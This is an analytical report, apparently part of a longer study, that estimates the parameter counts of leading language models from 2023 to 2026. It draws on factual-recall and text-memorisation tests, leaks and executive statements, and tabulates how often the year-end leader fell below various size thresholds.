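Removing the floor mattered because small models tend to guess instead of declining to answer. Models below 1 billion parameters scored about 5% with the floor and about −39% without it, while models above 500 billion parameters fell only from 57% to 51%. The line therefore became much steeper, with a tenfold increase in size adding about 28 points instead of 15. A ten-point lead corresponds to a model 4.8 times as large on the original line, but only 2.3 times as large on the steeper one.

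Benjamin and Lawrence also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about scientists involved a name shared by at least two well-cited researchers. Another question asks which country Cape Simpson is in and accepts only Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

With both problems fixed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence warned against taking this as the model's true size. They saw the change as evidence that the method depends too heavily on choices about scoring. But they confirmed that factual recall rises steadily with size and that total parameters predict it better than active ones.

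Li then revised the paper. Wrong answers no longer cost points, so no tier score can be negative and the question of a floor disappears. He also removed 89 ambiguous questions and fitted the line to 93 models:

accuracy = 0.159 × log10(size in billions) + 0.242

GPT-5.5 now scores 82.6%, which corresponds to 4.7 trillion parameters.

| Version | Points for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | GPT-5.5 | 90% prediction interval |
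|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | −1 | raised to 0 | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | −1 | kept | 1.5 trillion | 0.26 to 8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 0 | impossible | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15 trillion |

The change in scoring does not explain why Li's own estimate halved, because he got 4.9 trillion parameters even when he applied the original scoring rule, including its floor, to the revised data. Removing ambiguous questions moved the estimates for leading models by less than 5%, so the likely cause is some other change, perhaps in the set of models used to fit the line.

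The revised version is the best of the three. It has no penalty or floor to adjust, and it fits the models of known size more closely than scoring with a penalty and no floor does. Its 90% interval extends a factor of 3.2 either side of the estimate, compared with 5.7 for the replication. But above its range of well-tested models, the line is fitted to only two sizes: those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Kimi models with about 1 trillion parameters. Li warns that estimates above 1 trillion are less certain than the stated interval suggests.

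#### Refusals and other large errors

The revised formula gives an estimate of 236 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6 when both answer without extended reasoning. Anthropic is unlikely to have shrunk its flagship model by more than 80% within a few months. More likely, newer Opus models decline to answer more often when they are unsure. A refusal earns zero points even if the model knows the fact, so the formula underestimates the size of a cautious model.

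Two older Claude models show how strong this effect can be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of tier-five questions and scored 72.6% overall. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85% of them and scored 51.1% overall. The revised formula converts these scores to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. A 22-fold cut in size from one version to the next is not credible, though nobody can check how many of the refused questions Sonnet 4 could have answered.

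Restoring the penalty for wrong answers raises the size estimates for cautious models and lowers them for models that guess, which can change which of two models looks larger. With no penalty, Li's estimate is 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 2.2 trillion for GPT-4.1, which almost never answers that it does not know. With a two-point penalty and the floor restored, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion and the one for GPT-4.1 drops to 1.3 trillion.

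Li describes the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. However, the method can also err in the other direction, as the open-weight models show:

| Model | True size | Estimate from the revised formula |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, without reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 181 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 284 billion | 1.5 trillion |
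| GLM-4.7, with reasoning | 358 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Hermes 4 405B | 405 billion | 58 billion |

DeepSeek V4 Flash is the most worrying case for a record of leading models, because it has fewer than 500 billion parameters but is estimated to have close to the 1.6 trillion estimated for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The method measures how large a typical open-weight model would have to be to store as many facts as the model being tested. A company with better training data could store more facts in a smaller model.

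The stated interval may also be too narrow because Li excluded some open-weight models from the fit, either for refusing too often or because later training had damaged their recall. Excluding them is sensible for finding the general trend, but nobody can tell whether a closed model would have been excluded for the same reasons.

### Memorised texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests how well models remember texts that were almost certainly in all of their training data, rather than obscure facts. Given the words "be or not to be that is the", a model that has memorized *Hamlet* should continue with "question". Larger models can complete more of these fragments, including shorter ones.

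Nikolić used 37 well-known texts, including the Bible, *Alice in Wonderland* and the United States Constitution. For each text he drew 100 random fragments at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens. He asked each model for the next word in five phrasings and counted the answer as correct if any attempt produced it. He also tested four recent and obscure texts to see how well each model could guess without having memorised the passage.

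This produces 444 numbers per model: the accuracy for each text and length, both as measured and after subtracting the accuracy on the obscure texts. Nikolić reduced them to a single score, z, with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted average on which the models differ most. He then fitted a curve to 19 dense open-weight models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters:

size in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

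When he left out each dense model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true size. He therefore treats half the estimated size as a lower bound.

A direct comparison with the 19 dense models gives another lower bound. If a closed model beats a dense model across the texts by more than chance would explain, Nikolić assumes the closed model is at least as large. On pairs of dense models, about nine in ten of the test's results were correct. This comparison cannot give a bound above 405 billion parameters, because no dense model in the set is larger. The final figure for each closed model is the higher of the two bounds.

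For Opus 4.6, the curve gives 866 billion parameters, and the published bound is half of that, 433 billion. For GPT-4o, the curve gives 139 billion, half of which is about 70 billion. GPT-4o beat Cohere's Command A, which has 111 billion parameters, so the direct comparison gives a higher bound of 111 billion, and that is the one used.

These bounds can be very loose. Nikolić tested 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, and the bound ranged from 11% to 86% of a model's total parameters. The median was 31%, so the typical model was about three times as large as its bound. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has 1 trillion parameters, but its bound is 111 billion, the same as GPT-4o's bound.

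The 86% is probably a mistake. It belongs to WizardLM-2 8x22B, which Nikolić lists at 176 billion parameters, or 8 times 22 billion. But that model is a retrained version of Mixtral 8x22B, whose experts share some of their parameters, and Li lists Mixtral 8x22B at 141 billion. The bound of 151 billion is about 7% above the true size, so one of the 16 lower bounds failed. A model whose lower bound is just above a threshold may therefore still be below it.

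If Opus 4.6 is a mixture-of-experts model and its bound is as loose as the median one, it has about 1.4 trillion parameters. The same conversion gives about 360 billion for GPT-4o. These figures are close to Li's revised estimates of 1.6 trillion and 390 billion, the second calculated from GPT-4o's score of 65.4%. But Nikolić warns that no fixed multiplier links the bounds to true sizes. The full range of ratios would put Opus 4.6 between 400 billion and 3.9 trillion parameters.

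The estimates also disagree for some other models. For GPT-4.1, the curve gives 122 billion parameters, while Li's revised formula gives 2.2 trillion, 18 times as many. GPT-4.1's tendency to guess may raise its score on Li's test. If OpenAI trained it not to recite texts word for word, that would lower its score on Nikolić's test. Nikolić notes that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion and suggests that OpenAI kept its models at a fixed size. But the bounds are so loose that models of very different sizes could share the same one.

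Nikolić could not test models whose reasoning mode he couldn't turn off, because hidden reasoning might help them find the next word. This ruled out Google's Gemini Pro models and OpenAI's o-series. Both memory-based methods therefore lack usable estimates for Google's latest Pro models.

### Statements and leaks

A developer knows the size of its own model, so what it says is normally the best evidence. This evidence is strongest when the developer releases the weights, because anyone can then count the parameters. An executive's remark is weaker because nobody can check it, and the executive may round the figure or be thinking of a different version.

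Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has disclosed the sizes of several of them. In November 2025 he put Grok-3 and Grok-4 at 3 trillion parameters and the planned Grok-5 at 6 trillion. In April 2026 he said Grok 4.20 had 0.5 trillion. These disclosures allow a rare test of the estimates for closed models. Li's revised version gives 2.1 trillion for Grok-3, 2.0 trillion for Grok-4 and 0.69 trillion for Grok 4.20, all within a factor of 1.5 of Musk's figures.

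Before Musk's disclosure, Thompson had estimated that Grok-3 and Grok-4 each had 3 trillion parameters. He bases his estimates on prices, test results, a company's supply of chips, comparisons with open-weight models, rumours and private information from several laboratories. He presents the two matches as confirmation of this method, but they amount to one because Grok-4 uses the same underlying model as Grok-3. The method is also hard for others to evaluate because they cannot see the private information or how much weight he gives it.

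In April 2026, Musk also put Anthropic's Opus at 5 trillion parameters and Sonnet at 1 trillion. He may have heard these figures from former employees or suppliers, but as a rival he has no direct access to the models. He also had a motive to overstate the size of Opus, because a Grok model with one tenth as many parameters would then look more efficient. Opus 4.7 came out that same month, so he may have meant that version rather than Opus 4.6.

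His figure for Sonnet fits the other evidence well. Li's revised estimate for Sonnet 4.6 is 766 billion parameters, and Nikolić's lower bound is 405 billion. His figure for Opus fits less well because it is near the top of Li's interval of 0.5 trillion to 5.1 trillion. If Opus were five times as large as Sonnet, Li's line would predict a gap of 11 percentage points. The actual gap between the 4.6 versions is 5 points, which suggests that Opus is about twice as large. More frequent refusals by Opus could hide part of the difference, though Opus 4.6 does not seem to have been especially cautious.

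Press reports and rumours are the weakest kind of statement because the original source is usually anonymous. The best known is the figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, which Thompson traces to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. OpenAI has not confirmed it, but Erdil uses it without comment and Li lists it as if it were known. Li's revised formula, based on the factual-recall test, gives about 620 billion for GPT-4, with an interval that reaches 2.0 trillion, so the test is compatible with the rumour but gives it little support.

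Once a number like this circulates, later estimates may build on it and then appear to confirm it. In spring 2026, Musk, Thompson and the first version of Li's paper all put Opus at about 5 trillion parameters, and Thompson listed Li's figure as a match for his own. Li has since cut his estimate to 1.6 trillion. Thompson's method takes rumours and industry statements into account, so his figure may not be independent of claims like Musk's. The three matching figures are therefore much weaker evidence for 5 trillion than they seem.

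### What survives for GPT-4o and Opus 4.6

| Source | Method | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Price and speed | 200 billion (100 to 400 billion) | – |
| Li, first version | Factual recall | 720 billion (0.24 to 2.1 trillion) | 5.3 trillion (1.8 to 15.6 trillion) |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | Factual recall, corrected | – | 1.4 trillion (0.25 to 8.0 trillion) |
| Li, revised version | Factual recall | 390 billion (0.12 to 1.2 trillion) | 1.6 trillion (0.5 to 5.1 trillion) |
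| Nikolić | Memorised texts | at least 111 billion | at least 433 billion |
| Thompson | Mixed evidence | 200 billion | about 5 trillion |
| Musk | Rival's claim | – | 5 trillion (for "Opus") |

GPT-4o almost certainly has between 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four central estimates fall in that band, and the lower bound is just above 100 billion. It probably has fewer than 500 billion, since only Li's superseded first version gives a higher central estimate. This is less certain because the revised interval extends well past 500 billion.

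Opus 4.6 is clearly not small. Even the lowest figure in the table, the bottom of the replication's interval, is more than twice the 100-billion cutoff. The model very probably has more than 500 billion parameters. It is less clear whether it has more than 1 trillion, because all the central estimates are above 1 trillion but the intervals of both the replication and Li's revised version extend below it.

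If errors in the logarithm of size follow a bell curve, Li's revised interval implies that Opus 4.6 has about a 95% chance of exceeding 500 billion parameters and about a 75% chance of exceeding 1 trillion. By the same calculation, GPT-4o has about a 65% chance of being below 500 billion and about a 90% chance of being below 1 trillion. These figures are probably somewhat too extreme, because the method's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Flash was so far off.

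Given the same interval and level of confidence, some estimates are too close to a threshold to tell which side the model is on. For the 100-billion threshold, these are estimates between about 30 billion and 320 billion parameters. The range is roughly 160 billion to 1.6 trillion for the 500-billion threshold, and 310 billion to 3.2 trillion for the 1-trillion threshold. An estimate of 800 billion, for example, rules out a small model, but the model could still be above or below either of the higher thresholds.

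## The leading models of 2023 to 2026 and their likely sizes

No developer has published the size of a model that led at the end of 2023, 2024, 2025 or 2026, so the sizes below are estimated ranges. Most come from Li's revised factual-recall test, which covers more of the leaders than any other method. Where Li lists only a model's score, the size is calculated from that score using his formula.

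The early rankings also have a weakness, because Epoch AI created its index after 2024 and calculated its scores for 2023 and 2024 retrospectively. Of the three rankings, only Arena existed at the end of 2023.

### 2023: GPT-4 and the figure of 1.8 trillion

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and for almost a year no model scored higher on the Epoch index. GPT-4 has 126.2 points in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, while the best 2023 model from any other company, Anthropic's Claude Instant, has 121.1. In November OpenAI added GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version, which led Arena at the end of the year. Its Epoch score of 126.0 is almost the same as GPT-4's, so both models belong in the record.

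The news site Semafor published the first report on GPT-4's size in March 2023. According to The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, Semafor cited eight anonymous sources and put the model at 1 trillion parameters. A few months later, the programmer George Hotz claimed in an interview that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, which would total 1.76 trillion. The blogger Rickard, who repeated the claim, miscalculated the total as 1.2 trillion.

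In July 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a fuller account of GPT-4, which soon leaked past its paywall. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), SemiAnalysis reported that the model has about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token.

Hotz and SemiAnalysis give different numbers of experts but nearly the same total number of parameters. Hotz's figures come to 1.76 trillion (8 × 220 billion) and SemiAnalysis's to 1.78 trillion (16 × 111 billion). Hotz's 220 billion may be the combined size of the two experts that handle each token, since two 111-billion-parameter experts have 222 billion. If so, both accounts probably come from the same information and count as one source.

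NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added some support in March 2024, when his keynote at the company's annual conference mentioned a "GPT-MoE" (mixture of experts) with 1.8 trillion parameters. Many people took this to be GPT-4, as Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) noted. NVIDIA supplies OpenAI's chips, so its engineers may have known the true size, but they may also have used a number already well known in the industry.

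None of these accounts puts GPT-4 below 1 trillion parameters. Li's formula gives an estimate below 1 trillion, but its interval extends well above that figure. The leaks are detailed and consistent with each other, so GPT-4 probably had more than 1 trillion parameters and very probably more than 500 billion.

GPT-4 Turbo's size is harder to estimate because the leaks describe only the original GPT-4. OpenAI charged half as much for Turbo, which could mean it is smaller, but it scored higher on obscure facts, with 72.2% to GPT-4's 68.6% in Li's list. That puts the estimate for Turbo at 1.0 trillion parameters, with an interval of 330 billion to 3.3 trillion. By the bell-curve calculation used earlier for Opus 4.6, GPT-4 Turbo has about an 85% chance of exceeding 500 billion and an even chance of exceeding 1 trillion.

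### 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini and o1

Several models briefly held the record in 2024. Among models without reasoning, the top Epoch score passed from Claude 3 Opus in February to an update of GPT-4 Turbo, then to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and finally Gemini 2.0 Flash in December. Three of these models have usable size estimates, and the best estimates are all below 500 billion parameters. GPT-4o is estimated at 200 to 390 billion, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 400 billion (Erdil's guess), and Gemini 2.0 Flash at about 440 billion, based on its score of 66.3% on Li's test.

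At the end of the year, the rankings had different leaders. The November version of GPT-4o led Arena on 5 December with a score of 1,366, according to *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open. The next day Google released the experimental model Gemini-Exp-1206, which took first place and held it to the end of the month. Nobody has published a good estimate of its size. Its closest relatives on Li's test are Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 440 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 3.0 trillion, but those estimates are too far apart to help much. If the count had ended on 5 December, Arena's leader would probably have had fewer than 500 billion parameters.

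OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released on 17 December, was the leader on the Epoch index. It has 142.7 points, 7.5 more than Gemini 2.0 Flash, and their intervals do not overlap.

Many observers believe that OpenAI made o1 by training GPT-4o further to reason, which would not have added any parameters. *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal ifeng, traces all of OpenAI's main models from o1 to GPT-5.5 back to the GPT-4o generation. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If o1 was made from GPT-4o, then o1, the leader of 2024, is the same size as GPT-4o and probably has fewer than 500 billion parameters.

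Li's test suggests that o1 is larger than GPT-4o. It gives o1 a score of 73.6%, which corresponds to 1.3 trillion parameters, while GPT-4o's 65.4% corresponds to 390 billion. But reasoning can itself raise the score, because a model that thinks for longer sometimes retrieves a fact it would otherwise miss. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning and found an average gain of only 2.3 points, but Claude Opus 4.1 gained 14.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 with no change in parameters. Reasoning alone could therefore explain the 8.2-point gap between GPT-4o and o1.

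If o1 has the same parameters as GPT-4o, there is about a 65% chance that it has fewer than 500 billion parameters. If it does not, Li's estimate implies a chance of only about 10%. If the first case is 70% likely, the overall chance is just under one half. In either case, o1 is unlikely to have fewer than 100 billion parameters.

### Did o1-mini lead in autumn 2024?

OpenAI released two reasoning models on 12 September 2024, o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini. Epoch marks o1-mini as the one that set the record, with 136.6 points to o1-preview's 135.8. The previous best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 130. On the central scores, a model that OpenAI sold as its small version was the best in the world for three months, until o1 appeared on 17 December.

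o1-mini's lead over older models is solid, because even the bottom of its 90% interval is 133.0. Its 0.9-point lead over o1-preview is uncertain, because o1-preview's interval runs from 132.2 to 139.3. If the errors in the two scores are independent, o1-mini has only about a 60% chance of being the better model on this index. The two models are in the same order in an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, but this adds little evidence because the two versions share many test results.

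OpenAI never published the size of o1-mini, and Li did not test it. He did test three similar models:

| Model | Score | Size from Li's formula | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 55.4% | 92 billion | 29 to 290 billion |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 52.7% | 62 billion | 19 to 200 billion |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 65.0% | 370 billion | 115 billion to 1.2 trillion |

GPT-4o mini came out two months before o1-mini, and o3-mini was o1-mini's direct successor. If o1-mini was about as large as either, it may well have had fewer than 100 billion parameters, though the estimate for o4-mini suggests that "mini" models are not always that small. o1-mini is the best candidate since Chinchilla for a small model that ranked first, but its size and its lead over o1-preview are both in doubt, and it did not lead at the end of any year.

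### 2025: GPT-4.5 falls behind

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and called it its largest model so far. It charged $150 per million output tokens, fifteen times the price of GPT-4o. OpenAI never published a parameter count, and Li's results do not include the model. If OpenAI's description was accurate, GPT-4.5 had more parameters than the original GPT-4, so it probably had well over 1 trillion.

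GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the Epoch index, beating the previous record of 135.8 for models without reasoning. But o1 was already five points ahead of it, and o3-mini, whose name suggests a much smaller model, was almost four points ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason before answering and came out three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8.

GPT-4.5 also lost its advantage among models without reasoning. DeepSeek's March update of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 137.1 within a month, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 137.5 in April. GPT-4.5 did better with Arena's voters and took first place in early March, but Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it later that month. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API in July.

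A very large model thus failed to lead the benchmarks even on the day of its release, because it lacked its rivals' ability to reason. Its size may still have helped, since it scored about two points above the trend for models without reasoning on the Epoch index, which put it roughly four months ahead of that trend.

### 2025: Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 at the end of the year

All the models that set records in 2025 were reasoning models. The table leaves out o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which were slightly better versions of models already listed.

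| Model | Date | Epoch score | Li's estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March | 144.6 | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| o3 | 16 April | 147.1 | 2.1 trillion | 0.65 to 6.7 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 150.0 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 153.1 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December | 155.1 | 640 billion | 200 billion to 2.0 trillion |

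The year has two leaders because, at the end of December, Gemini 3 Pro led Arena, GPT-5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, and their order on the Epoch index depends on the version of the data. Claude Opus 4.5, which Li estimates has 890 billion parameters, was not first on any of the three. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that it was close behind GPT-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index.

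GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro can share one entry. Their scores on Li's test differ by only 0.8 points, which fits the common view that OpenAI's Pro versions run the same model with more computation. The scores correspond to 570 billion and 640 billion parameters. Taken at face value, they imply about a 40% chance that GPT-5.2 has fewer than 500 billion parameters and a 75% chance that it has fewer than 1 trillion.

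The estimate for GPT-5 is three times as high, so OpenAI may have shrunk the model or trained it to decline more questions. In a second test that bears on this, Li took obscure questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. Models trained separately almost never do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so 56% of the time, which suggests that they share their parameters. The rate was below 10% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and also between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

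GPT-5.2 was therefore probably more than a light revision of GPT-5, and its size may differ. But some of these comparisons rest on as few as 11 questions, and Li notes that a heavily retrained old model would look much like a new one. The test also cannot show whether the newer model is smaller. If GPT-5.2 only refuses more often, its true size is above the estimate.

Li has no usable estimate for Gemini 3 Pro, so the best substitute is the estimate for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is 3.0 trillion parameters. Google may have changed the size between generations, but Gemini 3 Pro was probably very large too, since it would have to be less than a third of that size to fall below 1 trillion.

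### 2026: three rankings with three leaders

The top model on the Artificial Analysis index changed at least every few months in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 led in February, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Claude Fable 5, the first public model in a new and more expensive Anthropic line, led in June. In July the cheaper Claude Opus 5 passed it, 61 points to 60, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported.

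The ranking kept changing in autumn. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place from Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives their scores as 60 and 59. Anthropic regained the lead on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November and came second.

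Fable 5.2 thus leads this index going into December, but only at its highest effort level. One level lower, it scores 62 and ties with its rivals, as Zvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Other companies lead other rankings. Fable 5 was first on Arena's text ranking on 7 July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, but Gemini 4 Carbon was first by 22 November. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported Epoch index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the models that came just before the November releases.

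OpenAI also does well on GDPx, a newer test of 206 professional tasks in areas such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. GDPx is not one of the three rankings used here, but this result suggests that the current OpenAI model is at least a serious candidate.

The leaders for 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic also sells the model behind Fable 5.2 as Claude Mythos 5.2. According to TecAdmin (2026), Mythos has fewer safeguards and only approved organisations can use it. Its access is too restricted for it to count as a leader, but any reliable evidence of its size would also apply to Fable.

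### Evidence for several trillion parameters

Li tested Fable 5, released in June, but not Fable 5.2. Fable 5 scored 80.5%, which gives an estimate of 3.5 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The estimate does not depend much on his method. It rises to 4.0 trillion if he fits the line only to mixture-of-experts models, and to between 4.3 and 5.8 trillion if he penalises wrong answers and keeps the floor on negative scores. All these estimates are extrapolations.

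Artificial Analysis found that accuracy on AA-Omniscience, its separate test of factual knowledge, rises with size among open-weight models. Fable 5 set a record on this test, mainly through wider knowledge rather than less guessing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* took this as a hint that Fable 5 may be larger than any earlier public Anthropic model. The test supports Li's ranking, though it measures the same kind of ability and has some of the same weaknesses. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest, which is also some evidence about the sizes of the November models.

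The nearest estimates for OpenAI's current models are for GPT-5.5, released in April. Li's revised formula gives 4.7 trillion parameters, and the replication gives 1.5 trillion. GPT-5.5 scored 17 points higher than GPT-4o on Li's test, which corresponds to a twelvefold difference in size. This is hard to reconcile with ifeng's claim that the two models have the same base, unless OpenAI found a way to store far more facts in the same number of parameters.

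Official prices are weak evidence that the new models are large. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8. GPT-6 Astra cost two and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But prices also change for other reasons. Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon on 1 December because an introductory offer had ended. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, yet its output costs $4.50 per million tokens, about a ninth of Fable 5.2's price. It uses only 71 billion parameters per token, and Alibaba may accept a thinner margin.

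Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1 and produces text up to 30% faster. Anthropic may have made the model smaller or may just run it more efficiently, so the estimate for Fable 5 is less certain when applied to Fable 5.2. Li's interval alone would imply a 96% chance that Fable 5 has more than 1 trillion parameters. About 90% seems more reasonable for Fable 5.2, and the chance is probably similar for GPT-6 Astra.

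Gemini 4 Carbon's size is the least certain of the three. No one has published an estimate of it, and the last Gemini Pro model that Li could measure properly is from 2025. If Google's best model is still roughly the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Carbon has more than 1 trillion parameters.

### The 10-trillion rumours

Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra are both rumored to have 10 trillion parameters. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has confirmed this, and no measurement supports that exact number.

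The parameter count for GPT-6 Astra comes from social media. An ifeng article from 10 August 2026 attributes its news about the model to posts on X by an account called ChrisGPT. It also mentions claims from July that OpenAI's next model would have about 10 trillion parameters and compete with Mythos and Fable. The article treats the number as a rumour and compares it with GPT-4's 1.8 trillion, which is also unconfirmed.

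Some commentators estimate that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters, based on how large a model would run efficiently on the chips that Anthropic is due to get from Google. A model of that size is plausible, but Anthropic need not have used all the memory available.

The rumoured sizes are compatible with Li's intervals for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which both include 10 trillion parameters, but for Fable 5 they are near the upper end and about three times the central estimate. Fable 5.2 is in the band from 1 trillion to 10 trillion whether it has 3.5 trillion or 10 trillion parameters. Only a model above 10 trillion would be in a higher band, and there is very little evidence for one.

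### The record for 2023 to 2026

This table continues the one for 2018 to 2022, but gives a low and a high estimate instead of a published size. All leaders are now models that the public can use. "Largest known model" means the largest model whose size was leaked or stated by its developer. Models with undisclosed sizes, such as GPT-4.5, may have been larger, so the relative sizes are rough. The low estimate for o1 assumes that it has the same number of parameters as GPT-4o.

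| Year | Leader | Low estimate | High estimate | Most likely size | Largest model known | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (Epoch) | 190 billion | 2.0 trillion | Above 1 trillion | GPT-4 (1.8 trillion, leaked) | 1 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (Arena) | 330 billion | 3.3 trillion | Above 500 billion | GPT-4 (1.8 trillion, leaked) | About 0.6 |
| 2024 | o1 (Epoch) | 100 billion | 4.1 trillion | Above 100 billion; even odds at 500 billion | GPT-4 (1.8 trillion, leaked) | 0.1 to 0.7 |
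| 2024 | Gemini-Exp-1206 (Arena) | – | – | Unknown | GPT-4 (1.8 trillion, leaked) | – |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 (Artificial Analysis; Epoch as Pro) | 180 billion | 2.0 trillion | 100 billion to 1 trillion | Grok-4 (3 trillion) | About 0.2 |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Arena) | 0.9 trillion (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 9.6 trillion (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Above 1 trillion | Grok-4 (3 trillion) | About 1 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis) | 1.1 trillion (Fable 5) | 11 trillion (Fable 5) | Above 1 trillion | Grok-4 (3 trillion) | About 1 |
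| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (Epoch) | 1.5 trillion (GPT-5.5) | 15 trillion (GPT-5.5) | Above 1 trillion | Grok-4 (3 trillion) | 1 or more |
| 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Arena) | – | – | Unknown, probably above 500 billion | Grok-4 (3 trillion) | – |

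## How often the leader has been below a given size

Two of the nine year-end leaders since 2018 had fewer than 100 billion parameters, and both date from before 2020. Four or five had fewer than 500 billion, and all nine probably had fewer than 10 trillion.

From 2023 on, the model that led the benchmarks was different from the one Arena's voters ranked first, so the table counts them separately. The benchmark leaders are GPT-4, o1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. The Arena leaders are GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini-Exp-1206, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon. The five earlier leaders, from BERT-Large to PaLM, are in both columns.

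| Total parameters | With benchmark leaders | With Arena leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 billion | 1 of 9 (11%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Below 100 billion | 2 of 9 (22%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Below 500 billion | 4 or 5 of 9 (44% or 56%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Below 1 trillion | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 to 7 of 9 (56% to 78%) |
| Below 10 trillion | 9 of 9 (100%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |

When a model's size is uncertain, the count places it on the more likely side of the threshold. A range means that at least one model is too close to the threshold to place. These models are o1 at 500 billion, and GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini-Exp-1206 at 1 trillion. Replacing Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra, the Epoch index's leader for 2026, does not change the counts.

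### Which years decide the counts

The two small leaders are BERT-Large and T5, and each was the largest general-purpose model of its year. If the count starts in 2020, none of the remaining seven leaders had fewer than 100 billion parameters, so the base rate for a small leader drops from 22% to zero. Among the benchmark leaders for those seven years, two or three had fewer than 500 billion (29% or 43%) and five had fewer than 1 trillion (71%). But seven years is a small sample. If a small model had a 35% chance of leading each year, there would still be about a 5% chance that none led in seven years.

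The rule for choosing leaders admits unreleased models before 2023 but excludes them afterwards. If only public models count throughout, GPT-3 or Jurassic-1 replaces Gopher in 2021, and text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT replaces PaLM in 2022. The number of leaders below 500 billion parameters then rises by one, provided that the OpenAI models of late 2022 were about as large as GPT-3. Li's factual-recall test supports that assumption. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023 as the model behind ChatGPT, scored 62.2%, which Li's formula converts to about 245 billion parameters.

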